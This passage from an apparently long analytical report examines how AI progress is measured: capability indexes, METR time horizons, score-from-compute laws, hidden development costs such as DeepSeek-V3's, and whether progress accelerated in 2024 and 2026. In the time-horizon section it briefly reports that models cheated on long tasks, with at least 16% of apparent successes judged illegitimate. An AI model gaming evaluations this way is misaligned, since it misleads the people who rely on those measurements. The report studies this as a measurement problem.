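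Distances in the ECI depend on the choice of the logistic curve. With that curve, an improvement from 98% to 99.8% on a benchmark is 2.3 times as large as an improvement from 50% to 73% on the same benchmark. With the S-shaped curve of the normal distribution, another standard choice, it is only 1.3 times as large. Both curves rank the scores in the same order, and benchmark results may not be enough to choose between them. The method also assumes that every benchmark follows the same curve apart from its difficulty and slope. If newer benchmarks follow a different curve, steady progress could look like an acceleration or a slowdown.

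Hours are a uniform unit of task length, but not of a model's ability. GPT-5, released in August 2025, has a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6, released six months later, has one of about 12 hours. Measured in hours, AI improved more than four times as much in those six months as in its entire history up to GPT-5. Measured in doublings, the improvement was 2.4 doublings, compared with 12 between GPT-2's two-second horizon and GPT-5's.

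The number of times a model's time horizon has doubled may be closer to what people mean by ability than the length of the horizon is. A maintainer who fixes a bug ten times faster than a contractor is not obviously ten times as capable. If each equal increase in difficulty multiplies the time people need by the same factor, a model whose ability grows steadily will have a time horizon that grows exponentially.

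That would explain why the ECI has risen roughly in a straight line while the time horizon has risen exponentially. Ho and colleagues found that a simple formula converts capability on their scale into a horizon in minutes:

horizon = e^(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

Every increase of 0.19 in capability doubles the horizon.

| Model | Capability | Horizon from the formula | METR's measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
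| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 4 minutes | 4 minutes |
| o3 | 2.51 | 108 minutes | 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 minutes | 137 minutes |

Some agreement is expected, since Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to METR's data. Still, the straight line and the exponential appear to describe the same progress. Neither shape is enough to determine whether capability itself is growing linearly or exponentially.

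Successive doublings of the time horizon are not equally difficult. Nguyen and Fithian reanalyzed METR's results for 26 models without assuming that a task's difficulty rises in proportion to the logarithm of the time it takes humans. They found that difficulty hardly changes between tasks of about 2 minutes and tasks of about 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their method predicted success on unseen groups of tasks more accurately than the standard approach on all 12 measures they used, and most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

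Nguyen and Fithian's model also estimates each AI's ability before converting it into time. After rescaling, these estimates are almost identical to METR's time horizons on a logarithmic scale. They match METR's horizons more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own time horizons do. METR's chart may therefore track general ability on its task suite better than it tracks the length of task an AI can do.

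The best reply to the objection is that many uses of these measures do not need equal steps. Stretching or squeezing a scale changes neither the order of the models nor how far one trails another in time. To place DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier, CAISI needed to know only which earlier model performed equally well and when that model came out.

Forecasts can also work without equal steps. A prediction that models will complete half of a given set of 40-hour tasks by a certain date can be checked whatever the scale. The ECI method has some predictive value, since it explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of models' time horizons. Individual benchmarks with enough data typically explained about 62%.

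A sudden change of pace is easier to establish than a gradual one. If progress doubles in speed on a particular date, the break remains visible under any smooth stretching of the scale, whereas a gradual acceleration can be made to look like steady progress or a slowdown. But a scale can also create a break, as METR's does if difficulty is nearly flat for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes and then starts to rise. Statements such as "twice as capable" depend on the choice of scale and should be replaced with statements about particular tasks.

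### From training compute to scores

Models trained with more compute generally score higher on benchmarks. *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) compared models on two benchmarks. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, most models trained with less than 10^24 FLOP did little better than guessing. Above that level, scores rose by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute. On MATH Level 5, scores rose by about 17 points per tenfold increase, with much more scatter.

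These figures don't isolate the effect of compute, because models trained with more compute also tend to be newer, and newer models outperformed older ones trained with the same amount. The comparison also leaves out many of the best models, including o1, because Epoch AI had no compute estimates for them.

Scores on individual tasks are harder to predict than loss. Loss falls whenever the model gives the correct text a slightly higher probability, but a score changes only when a wrong answer becomes right. Suppose a problem has 20 steps and one mistake ruins the answer. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time solves the problem 12% of the time. At 95% per step it solves 36%, and at 99% it solves 82%. A smooth improvement in each step can therefore look like a sudden jump in the score. A benchmark mixes many such problems, so how its score rises depends on which ones it includes.

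Developers have usually made the prediction in two stages, first from compute to loss or a similar quantity, and then from that quantity to the score. Errors in the first stage carry over into the second. Krajewski and colleagues, who work at Apple, instead predict the score directly:

−ln Q = A / C^α

Q is the score, corrected for guessing where necessary, C is training compute, and A and α are constants fitted for each benchmark. For example, if α is 0.2 and a model scores 50%, the law predicts these scores at other levels of compute:

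| Compute relative to the 50% model | Predicted score |
|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | 6% |
| 1/100 | 18% |
| 1/10 | 33% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 100 | 76% |
| 1,000 | 84% |

The gain from each tenfold increase is largest in the middle, at about 17 points, and shrinks toward both ends.

Krajewski and colleagues fitted the law to training runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and then predicted the scores of runs up to 6.7 times larger. The error averaged 2.0 percentage points across 12 benchmarks but reached 5.6 on a set of school mathematics problems. This is good evidence that scores can be predicted under one fixed training recipe. But the largest runs used less than a hundredth of the example model's compute, and none of the models had received the post-training that now accounts for much of the progress in mathematics and programming.

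Zhang and colleagues included post-training by asking a different question: what is the best score a developer can expect from a given amount of pretraining compute? They combined results for about 5,000 existing models with about 2,000 that they evaluated themselves. For each level of compute, they estimated the score that only 2% of models exceed. These are the results at 10^24 FLOP, about a sixth of the example model's compute:

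| Benchmark | Main ability tested | Attainable score |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 83% |
| BBH | Varied reasoning problems | 70% |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge across many subjects | 56% |
| MATH Level 5 | Competition mathematics | 54% |
| MuSR | Reasoning about long stories | 54% |
| GPQA | Advanced science | 42% |

Zhang and colleagues tested whether these limits last by fitting them to older models and checking them against newer ones. On BBH, MMLU-Pro, MuSR and GPQA, the share of newer models under the limit stayed within two percentage points of the expected 98%. In mathematics the limit kept rising, so older estimates soon became too low.

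Post-training also made the relationship between scores and compute more regular. Base models trained with more compute often scored lower than those trained with less, but the best post-trained scores rose steadily with compute. On MMLU-Pro, base models were already close to the score attainable after post-training, while in mathematics and instruction following they were far below it. Pretraining compute therefore seems to predict the best score a model can reach after post-training better than it predicts the base model's score.

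The limits describe what developers have achieved so far, and a new method could exceed them. They also include only pretraining compute, so distillation or very long reinforcement learning can make a model look unusually efficient.

Pretraining loss can help predict how well a model will score after reinforcement learning. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), models with lower pretraining loss scored higher after the same amount of reinforcement learning, and the relationship became more consistent as that amount increased. Loss was less predictive of scores before reinforcement learning. A forecaster would therefore need to know both how good the base model is and how much reinforcement learning follows.

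When a model's training compute is unknown, its results on other benchmarks can partly replace compute as a predictor of performance. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) uses the strong correlations between standard benchmarks to predict how models from different families will perform on further tasks.

None of these scores includes the cost of making the system. The ECI equation has terms for capability, difficulty and slope, and METR's curve uses only human times and the AI's successes and failures. A model would get the same score whether its developer had spent a billion dollars on training environments, found a cheap new method or distilled a rival's system.

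## Costs outside the final training run

The FLOP count for the final training run leaves out experiments, data, staff, earlier models and the compute used to run the model. Companies publish few of these costs, so outsiders estimate them from news reports, stock-market filings and the rental price of chips.

### Experiments and failed runs

The estimate that OpenAI's final training runs took about a tenth of its research and development (R&D) compute in 2024 is based on figures that journalists saw in documents for investors. The figures included $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute. The $1 billion was only one year's share, because OpenAI spreads the cost of research compute over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which puts research compute at $2 billion and all R&D compute at $5 billion. If OpenAI used three years, the total would be $6 billion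 and the final runs' share would fall to 8%.

Final runs took about $500 million of this, most of it for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's ranges for that run are 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips, 90 to 165 days, and $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Taking a middle value from each range gives

63,000 chips × 122 days × 24 hours × $2.12 ≈ $390 million.

The other $4.5 billion paid for failed experiments, synthetic data, basic research and probably early work on later models.

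Denain and Wu compared three companies. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, both Chinese, and 9.6% at OpenAI. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Leaving out the Hailuo models lowers MiniMax's share to about 12%, but that figure is too low because the total still includes the research behind those models.

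These are shares of spending, not of FLOP. Chips sit idle more often during experiments, while jobs fail or researchers look for bugs. If experiments achieve half the utilization of final runs, a final run that accounts for 10% of spending accounts for 18% of the FLOP.

Newer figures for the leading companies do not separate final training runs from other research. Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*), and less than a third of that went to serving customers. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget according to Epoch AI. The 10% figure may therefore be out of date for both companies.

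*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) used a range of 1.2 to 4 for the ratio of total development compute to final-run compute, based on models such as GPT-3 and BLOOM. OpenAI's spending in 2024 implies a ratio of about ten. These ratios are not strictly comparable, because the earlier range covers the development of a single model, while OpenAI's total includes research that may benefit several.

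Academic projects show the same pattern on a small scale, and some publish exact counts. *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (2019) examined the logs of one prize-winning language model. Its developers ran 4,789 training jobs over 172 days, using 27 years of chip time. The main published experiments for *DeepLoop* (2026), a study of networks that run the same layers repeatedly, took about 3,700 chip-hours. Experiments left out of the main paper took another 7,000.

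### DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million

The best-known cost figure for a language model, $5.576 million for DeepSeek-V3, covers only the final training run. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 2.664 million chip-hours for pretraining, 119,000 for extending the length of text the model can handle, and 5,000 for post-training. The cost figure is the total, 2.788 million chip-hours, multiplied by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

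Many commentators in early 2025 treated this figure as the cost of creating the model. The report states that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments on network designs, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries and anything DeepSeek paid for text, since it is only the number of chip-hours multiplied by an hourly price.

The $5.6 million figure for DeepSeek-V3 is still useful when compared with the cost of another final training run. GPT-4.5's final run cost about $390 million, roughly 70 times as much. OpenAI's whole R&D compute budget for a year is about 900 times DeepSeek's figure, but that ratio compares a year of a company's research with a single training run.

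### Data, training environments and staff

Developers can download much of their pretraining text for free, but they pay to filter it, license some of it and generate more. These costs are hard for outsiders to estimate. The Decoder reports, for example, that DeepSeek did not name the datasets used to train V4-Pro or the sources of any licenses.

Experts have to write or check many of the tasks used in reinforcement learning. Suppose a developer commissions 10,000 tasks that each take an expert ten hours at $100 an hour. The tasks cost $10 million, about as much as the example model's entire final run. If the 70-billion-parameter model makes 16 attempts at each task, with 10,000 tokens per attempt, it uses about 9 × 10^20 FLOP. At 10% utilization, that costs less than $10,000. Even a hundred rounds of this training would cost less than $1 million, so the FLOP count would leave out almost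 all of the expense.

AI companies spend heavily on such material. In September 2025 The Information reported that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments over the following year. For comparison, Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's 2025 spending on R&D compute at $4.1 billion, based on press reports of the company's projections. The research firm SemiAnalysis has reportedly estimated that AI laboratories spend single-digit billions of dollars on data made by people.

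Staff costs are also substantial. For every dollar of R&D compute, MiniMax spent about 34 cents on staff in the first nine months of 2025, and Z.ai spent 39 cents in the first half of that year. No separate figure for Anthropic's staff costs is public, but staff and its other expenses together came to about $2.9 billion in 2025, so staff costs were at most 71 cents per dollar of R&D compute.

### What distillation leaves out

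A developer that trains on a stronger model's answers benefits from all the research behind that model but pays only for the answers. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude in this way. If each exchange contained 2,000 output tokens, priced at $15 to $25 per million, the answers would have cost $390,000 to $650,000, about a ten-thousandth of Anthropic's R&D compute spending in 2025. The number of exchanges does not measure how much they improved MiniMax's models.

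Copying could also explain why final runs take a larger share of R&D compute at MiniMax than at OpenAI. A company that already knows which methods work can skip many experiments. Denain and Wu find this explanation plausible but consider the evidence inconclusive, because Z.ai also trails the leaders, yet its share is close to OpenAI's.

When a company distills one of its own models into another, the compute used to train the first is also easy to miss. DeepSeek built V4 by merging ten separately trained specialist models, according to Kili Technology's *Data Story* (2026), so a count that covers only the last merging step leaves out the training of all ten. DeepSeek-V3 learned some of its reasoning from a model in the company's R1 series, and the 5,000 chip-hours listed for V3's post-training do not include that model's training.

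Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) observes that heavily distilled models seem more brittle than others and tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks. Part of the apparent saving from distillation may therefore come from a loss of ability that benchmarks do not detect.

### Scores and run-time budgets

A model's setting for reasoning effort can change its score as much as switching to another model. Artificial Analysis ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at five effort settings on its Intelligence Index, which combines tests of knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. The price column multiplies the output tokens by OpenAI's price of $50 per million:

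| Effort setting | Score | Output tokens, whole index | Price of output tokens | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 10.3 million | $515 | 3.1 |
| Medium | 52 | 18.2 million | $910 | 6.6 |
| High | 55 | 25.6 million | $1,280 | 8.0 |
| Extra high | 55 | 32.3 million | $1,615 | 9.4 |
| Maximum | 57 | 54.3 million | $2,715 | 19.2 |

Raising Astra's effort setting from low to medium adds nine points for about $400, while raising it from high to maximum adds two points for more than $1,400. At low effort, Astra scores just below the median of 44 for comparable models, and at maximum effort it is among the leaders. A buyer therefore learns little from a published score of 57 without also knowing the effort setting and the cost, which averaged $6.24 per task at maximum effort, including input tokens. OpenAI has since replaced this model with GPT-6.2 Astra.

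Cost per task also depends on the kind of task. Astra's best run on ARC-AGI-3 cost $342 per game, about 55 times its average cost per task on the Intelligence Index.

The same number of tokens can cost very different amounts from different models. When DeepSeek released V4 Pro, it charged $3.48 per million output tokens, compared with $25 for Claude Opus 4.7 and $30 for GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder. For the price of one answer from GPT-5.5, a user could buy more than eight answers of the same length from V4 Pro and choose the best. Prices are an imperfect measure of compute because they include profit margins, which vary between companies.

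A model's score can depend on how much is spent running it. In an early demonstration in December 2024, ARC Prize tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 on 100 private puzzles from ARC-AGI-1. The same trained model scored 75.7% with six attempts per puzzle, at about $20 a puzzle, and 87.5% with 1,024 attempts per puzzle, which used 172 times as much compute. At the same price per token, the larger run would have cost about $3,400 a puzzle.

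### Are recent gains affordable?

If newer models do better mainly because they spend more on each task, people may not be able to afford the abilities that benchmarks record. In December 2025 Toby Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, argued that this was starting to happen. Ord divided the cost of a task by its length in human working time:

hourly cost = cost of a task at the model's time horizon / time horizon

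An agent that spends $20 on a task that takes a person two hours costs $10 per hour of human work. If horizons triple each year and the cost per task also triples, this hourly cost stays the same. If the cost per task grows faster, agents become less competitive with people even as they take on longer tasks.

METR's total spending on its tests cannot settle the question, because METR keeps running a model well after extra tokens have stopped helping. Ord instead used a METR chart that shows the horizon each model reaches at different spending limits. The models' lowest hourly costs ranged from $0.40 for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for o3, compared with about $120 for human engineers. Costs were much higher near each model's longest horizon, rising to $13 an hour for Grok 4 and $350 for o3. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks.

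Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially and that practical use would fall further behind METR's trend. But the sample was small, and METR had estimated the costs of o3 and GPT-5 from the price of o1, an expensive older model. Ord warned that the true costs of OpenAI's models might be several times lower.

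Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* takes the opposite view. A commenter on that post proposed checking whether the cost per task doubles faster than the time horizon does. A later, more detailed analysis on Redwood's blog ran a similar check. For each model, it compared the cost of tokens with the cost of human labor on tasks near the model's 50% horizon that the model had completed. Current frontier models cost roughly 3% as much as people, and the ratio had not risen as horizons grew.

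The Redwood analysis also limited spending on each task to a fraction of what it would cost to have a human do it. Time horizons since 2024 had doubled about every three months with no limit, and they doubled at about the same rate with a limit of one thirty-second of the human cost.

The two sides disagree mainly about which cost to divide by which task length. A 50% horizon comes from a curve fitted to all the tasks, so successes on four-hour tasks can raise a model's horizon to 1.6 hours. Ord's method needs a spending limit high enough to pay for those four-hour tasks, but divides that limit by 1.6 hours. According to the Redwood analysis, this overstates typical hourly costs by a factor of 9 to 64. GPT-5's successes on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, while Ord's method required a limit of more than $10 to reach a horizon in that range.

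Redwood's method is better for judging whether companies can afford to use these models, but it probably understates their cost somewhat. A model is more likely to succeed on the easier tasks of a given length, which also tend to need fewer tokens. The 3% figure also leaves out failed attempts and human checking. A person paid $120 an hour costs $240 for a two-hour task, and 3% of that is about $7. If half the model's attempts fail at the same cost, and a person at the same hourly rate spends ten minutes checking each attempt, a success costs about $54, or 23% of the human cost. Checking accounts for $40 of the $54.

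A constant ratio also means the cost of a task grows with its length. A company with a fixed budget of $1 per task would see slower progress than one willing to spend 3% of the human cost on tasks of any length. But extra spending alone cannot explain the longer horizons. In the chart Ord used, every model eventually stops improving as its budget grows, so older models could not have matched the newest ones at any price.

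Ord has also argued that reinforcement learning helps mainly by enabling models to make good use of longer reasoning. In OpenAI's charts for o1, a hundredfold increase in run-time compute raised accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Ord inferred that matching the first gain would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute. Epoch AI accepts that much of the benefit comes through longer outputs but gives the 10,000-fold figure little weight. The charts have few points and no numbers on their compute axes, and better training methods can make reinforcement learning much more productive.

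The cost of reaching any fixed level of capability is also falling. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, so the total cost fell only about threefold in those eight months. Epoch AI roughly estimates that costs generally fall five- to tenfold a year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first completes it would cost $500 two years later.

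This decline may slow if small models reach a limit on what they can learn from larger ones, but new hardware should still help. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for raw computing power, because running agents also depends on memory and communication between chips. High costs at release may therefore delay widespread use of a new ability by a year or two, but the evidence does not suggest they will prevent it.

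### A cost account for DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek-V3 is a good model for a fuller account because its developer published the chip-hours of its final run. The estimates for other research compute and staff borrow ratios from companies that published more about their spending:

| Cost | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | $5.33 million | Hours published, price assumed |
| Extension to longer texts | $0.24 million | Hours published, price assumed |
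| Post-training | $0.01 million | Hours published, price assumed |
| Experiments, failed runs and other R&D compute | $19 million to $52 million | Estimated |
| Staff | $8 million to $23 million | Estimated |
| Buying and preparing data, apart from compute and staff | Unknown | Unknown |
| Outside models and methods it built on | Unknown | Barnett's lower bound covers only some published experiments |
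| Run-time compute | 7.4 × 10^10 FLOP per token | Calculated from 37 billion active parameters |

The estimate for other R&D compute assumes that the final run made up 9.6% to 22.6% of the total, the range Denain and Wu found. Dividing $5.576 million by these shares gives a total of $25 million to $58 million, and subtracting the final run leaves the other R&D compute. The estimate for staff costs applies MiniMax's ratio of 34 cents per dollar and Z.ai's ratio of 39 cents to the total before that subtraction.

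The published and estimated costs add up to between $33 million and $81 million, or 6 to 15 times the widely quoted figure. The true amount could lie outside this range. DeepSeek may have needed fewer experiments than OpenAI because it could learn from others' work, or more because it developed many of its own methods. Some of its research also benefited later models, so how much of that cost to assign to V3 is a matter of judgment.

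Run-time compute has no fixed total because it depends on how much people use the model. Training takes about three times as much compute per token as running the model, so the two totals become equal once the model has processed about three times as many tokens in use as it did in training. For DeepSeek-V3, which trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, that is about 44 trillion tokens.

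## Whether progress has accelerated, measure by measure

AI progress has accelerated on several measures, but not on all of them and not at the same time. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizon began to rise faster in 2024, while OpenAI's prediction loss began to fall faster in early 2026. Researchers typically identify such changes by testing whether two straight lines with different slopes fit the data better than one line.

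Acceleration is harder to test for with the other measures. There is no comparable series of description length or data efficiency measurements for frontier models. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 reached the maximum within months, but scores on any single test can rise quickly through the middle of its range. Training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with no clear sign of faster growth in 2026.

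### The Epoch Capabilities Index

OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, in September 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found that frontier progress sped up by 90% in April 2024, five months before those releases. The date of the acceleration is therefore uncertain by at least a few months.

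The newest scores are above the 14-point trend. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026. *The Epoch Brief* of November 11, 2026, gives 169 for GPT-6 Astra and a record 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, which GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied a week later. A rise of 11.5 points in five months equals about 27 points a year. It is too early to call this a second break, because the rise depends on very few models and the 90% confidence interval for Fable 5 alone runs from 159.3 to 165.8.

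The frontier trend also combines companies that sped up at different times. The forum user nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) that the 2024 break was a break in OpenAI's models, which then led the index for a while. Anthropic's models show no break in 2024 but roughly doubled their pace in late 2025. Epoch AI's scores support this, with Anthropic's best score rising by about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and by about 24 points a year from then to Fable 5.2. Each company seems to have doubled its pace once, so the industry as a whole has not doubled its pace twice.

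### Time horizons

METR's original data, covering 2019 to 2025, showed the 50% time horizon doubling about every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found faster growth among recent models:

| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, enlarged task suite |
|---|---|---|
| All since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Released since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Released since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

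The first figure in the last column relies on the original tasks for models older than 2023. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR later corrected an error in its curve fitting, which put the doubling time since 2023 at about 129 days, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158. A horizon grows 3.6-fold a year if it doubles every 196 days, sevenfold if it doubles every 129 days, and 17-fold if it doubles every 89 days.

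Growth sped up on both sets of tasks, but how much depends on the set. On the enlarged suite, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 are 35% and 57% lower and GPT-5's is 55% higher, which makes the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

Errors in the human completion times seem to matter less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for failed human attempts and for tasks that no human finished. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. An error that affects all tasks alike changes every model's horizon by the same factor, so the growth rate stays the same.

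Errors that affect only long tasks are more serious, because they distort the newest models' results most. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its most skilled people, it has underestimated how long those tasks normally take, and true growth is faster than measured. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR. Cheating by models has the opposite effect, making measured growth faster than true growth. Metavert reports that, on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate.

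The latest measurements do not clearly show another acceleration in 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, has a horizon of about 12 hours. GPT-6 Astra's horizon is reported as about a working week. If that means 40 hours, the horizon grew 3.3-fold in the seven months between the two models, doubling about every 120 days. That is close to the 129-day trend, though the two horizons come from different tasks and the GPT-6 Astra figure is secondhand.

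### Epoch AI's comparison of four measures

A flexible curve can fit past data well and still forecast badly. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) therefore compared eight kinds of curve by how well they predicted data they had not been fitted to. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a finite date. The researchers fitted each curve to the data up to some date, measured its errors over the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated this. They also tried several ways of preparing the data, including one designed to keep more frequent releases from looking like faster progress.

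Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023: the ECI, the logarithm of the time horizon, and an index built from several mathematics benchmarks. For each, the best fit was two separate straight lines, one for non-reasoning models and one for reasoning models. The reasoning line started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

Several curves that keep accelerating predicted each measure nearly as well as a single change in speed did. The data therefore do not show whether progress changed speed once or is still speeding up, and any long forecast depends heavily on which is true.

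The fourth measure, based on a programming benchmark called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration, since a single straight line fitted it best. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not aimed their reinforcement learning at such conditions. The benchmark also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a real acceleration.

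The three measures that accelerated consist largely of programming and mathematics tasks, where a program can check the answer and reinforcement learning works well. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much. The three measures also cover many of the same models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent results would be.

Results from real workplaces give some support to that doubt. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the institute's standard for an employee. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from ECI scores with figures OpenAI and Google have published on their internal use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as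 long as Google's. Such a gap is not surprising, since real work is messier than a benchmark. Growth is more relevant here, and Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolated one between June and October 2026, although this is a short record from one company.

### Prediction loss

In Cotra and Denain's two-line fit, which leaves out OpenAI's newest internal model, OpenAI's loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Going from a loss of 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the earlier rate and less than five months at the later one. METR has since given a range of about four to ten times for the speedup, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

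Scaling laws suggest the opposite, a gradual slowdown. In the Chinchilla equation, each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the excess loss, the part above the minimum set by the text itself. If compute grows fivefold a year, it removes about 22% of the remaining excess each year, so the yearly reductions shrink. If the excess started at 0.30, the loss would fall by 0.066 in the first year, 0.052 in the second and 0.040 in the third.

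The same rule can be used in reverse to estimate how fast effective compute, which counts both physical compute and better methods, would have to grow to produce the observed declines. The answer depends on the floor, which nobody knows. The table uses two possible floors and assumes a starting loss of 0.91 for the earlier period and 0.90 for the later one:

| Assumed floor | Yearly growth in effective compute if loss falls by 0.022 | If loss falls by 0.156 |
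|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1.6-fold | 114-fold |
| 0.30 | 1.3-fold | 7-fold |

These figures are only illustrative, because the 30% rule comes from DeepMind's models and a different kind of text. For comparison, fivefold growth in compute and threefold growth in efficiency would together give 15-fold growth. The pace in 2026 could be far above that or somewhat below it, but the pace before 2026 was far below it in either case, so the earlier slow growth needs explaining at least as much as the faster growth in 2026.

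Mowshowitz mentions a change of tokenizer that may not have been corrected for, which could explain part of the slow period. If the new tokenizer splits the test code into 5% fewer tokens, for example, the later models' losses would be about 0.04 too high to compare with GPT-4's. Correcting them would raise the earlier rate of decline to around 0.035 a year and reduce the ratio between the two slopes from seven to about four, but it would not remove the break.

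METR says Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. This makes it less likely that the whole break is a measurement error at OpenAI. The change may be smaller for Anthropic partly because its loss kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was nearly flat.

Neither the ECI nor the METR Capability Index, METR's own combined score, has a matching break in early 2026. In a research note described by Techkoll, METR offers a hypothesis that could explain this. Models differ in how much they gain from producing more tokens before they answer. Scores on the two indexes reflect that skill because models can use as many tokens as they need, but a base model's loss does not measure it. If OpenAI's earlier progress came mainly from better use of tokens and its recent progress comes more from pretraining, the indexes could rise steadily while the loss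 curve bends.

### What could explain the breaks

Reinforcement learning is the best explanation for the break in 2024. It initially used very little compute, so developers could multiply that amount many times over at modest expense. The timing fits, and the acceleration was clearest on tasks with answers that a program can check. If this is the cause, the boost could fade as reinforcement learning's compute use catches up with pretraining's, although the ECI has stayed on its faster trend for two years.

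It cannot directly explain the break in loss, since, as Kaplan notes, loss does not depend on this stage of training. It might contribute indirectly if developers pretrain new models on text written by earlier reasoning models.

The explanation by gw, that OpenAI was catching up after two years of stalled pretraining, fits the timing of the break in OpenAI's loss well. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The model dates from around March 2026, close to the break. A catch-up would also explain why OpenAI's loss had fallen so slowly before and why the change is smaller for Anthropic, whose loss had kept falling. But it cannot explain why Anthropic's decline sped up at all.

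More code in the training data could also lower OpenAI's loss, because the company tests on code. Raschka mentions choosing the share of code as one source of further gains in pretraining. If a developer raised that share from 10% to 40% without enlarging the dataset, the model would train on four times as much code. If only code helped the model predict code, the corrected Chinchilla equation implies that the part of the excess loss due to limited data would shrink by about 40%, with no extra compute. Other text helps too, so the real effect would be smaller. OpenAI could test this explanation by publishing the same models' losses on ordinary prose.

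Better methods and data contributed to progress, but steady improvement does not produce a sudden break. The efficiency gains that Patel and Han measured, for example, were spread over six years. To cause a break, improvements would have to arrive much faster than before or reach the largest models all at once. The catch-up explanation includes the second possibility.

The remaining candidate is help from AI itself. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast.

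Some evidence from individual researchers makes a sizable effect plausible. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people tried to make a training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others did in eight hours, a 1.8-fold speedup. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that Anthropic's report of an eightfold increase in code merged per contributor implies that coding agents more than double its researchers' productivity. But a company's progress also depends on computing power and on how long experiments take, so it will speed up less than its researchers do on one task.

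nostalgebraist raises a stronger objection. OpenAI's similar speedup in 2024 came before coding agents were good enough to explain it, and people attributed it to reinforcement learning. Anthropic's speedup in late 2025 could be the same effect arriving a year later.

The size of Anthropic's acceleration is also uncertain. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's chart of Anthropic's internal capability index with different sets of models. A one-time jump when the larger Mythos models arrived, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, also fits the data well. A bigger model could produce such a jump even if research had not sped up. AI help probably contributed to progress in 2026, but the trends alone are not enough to determine how much.

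### What depends on the scale

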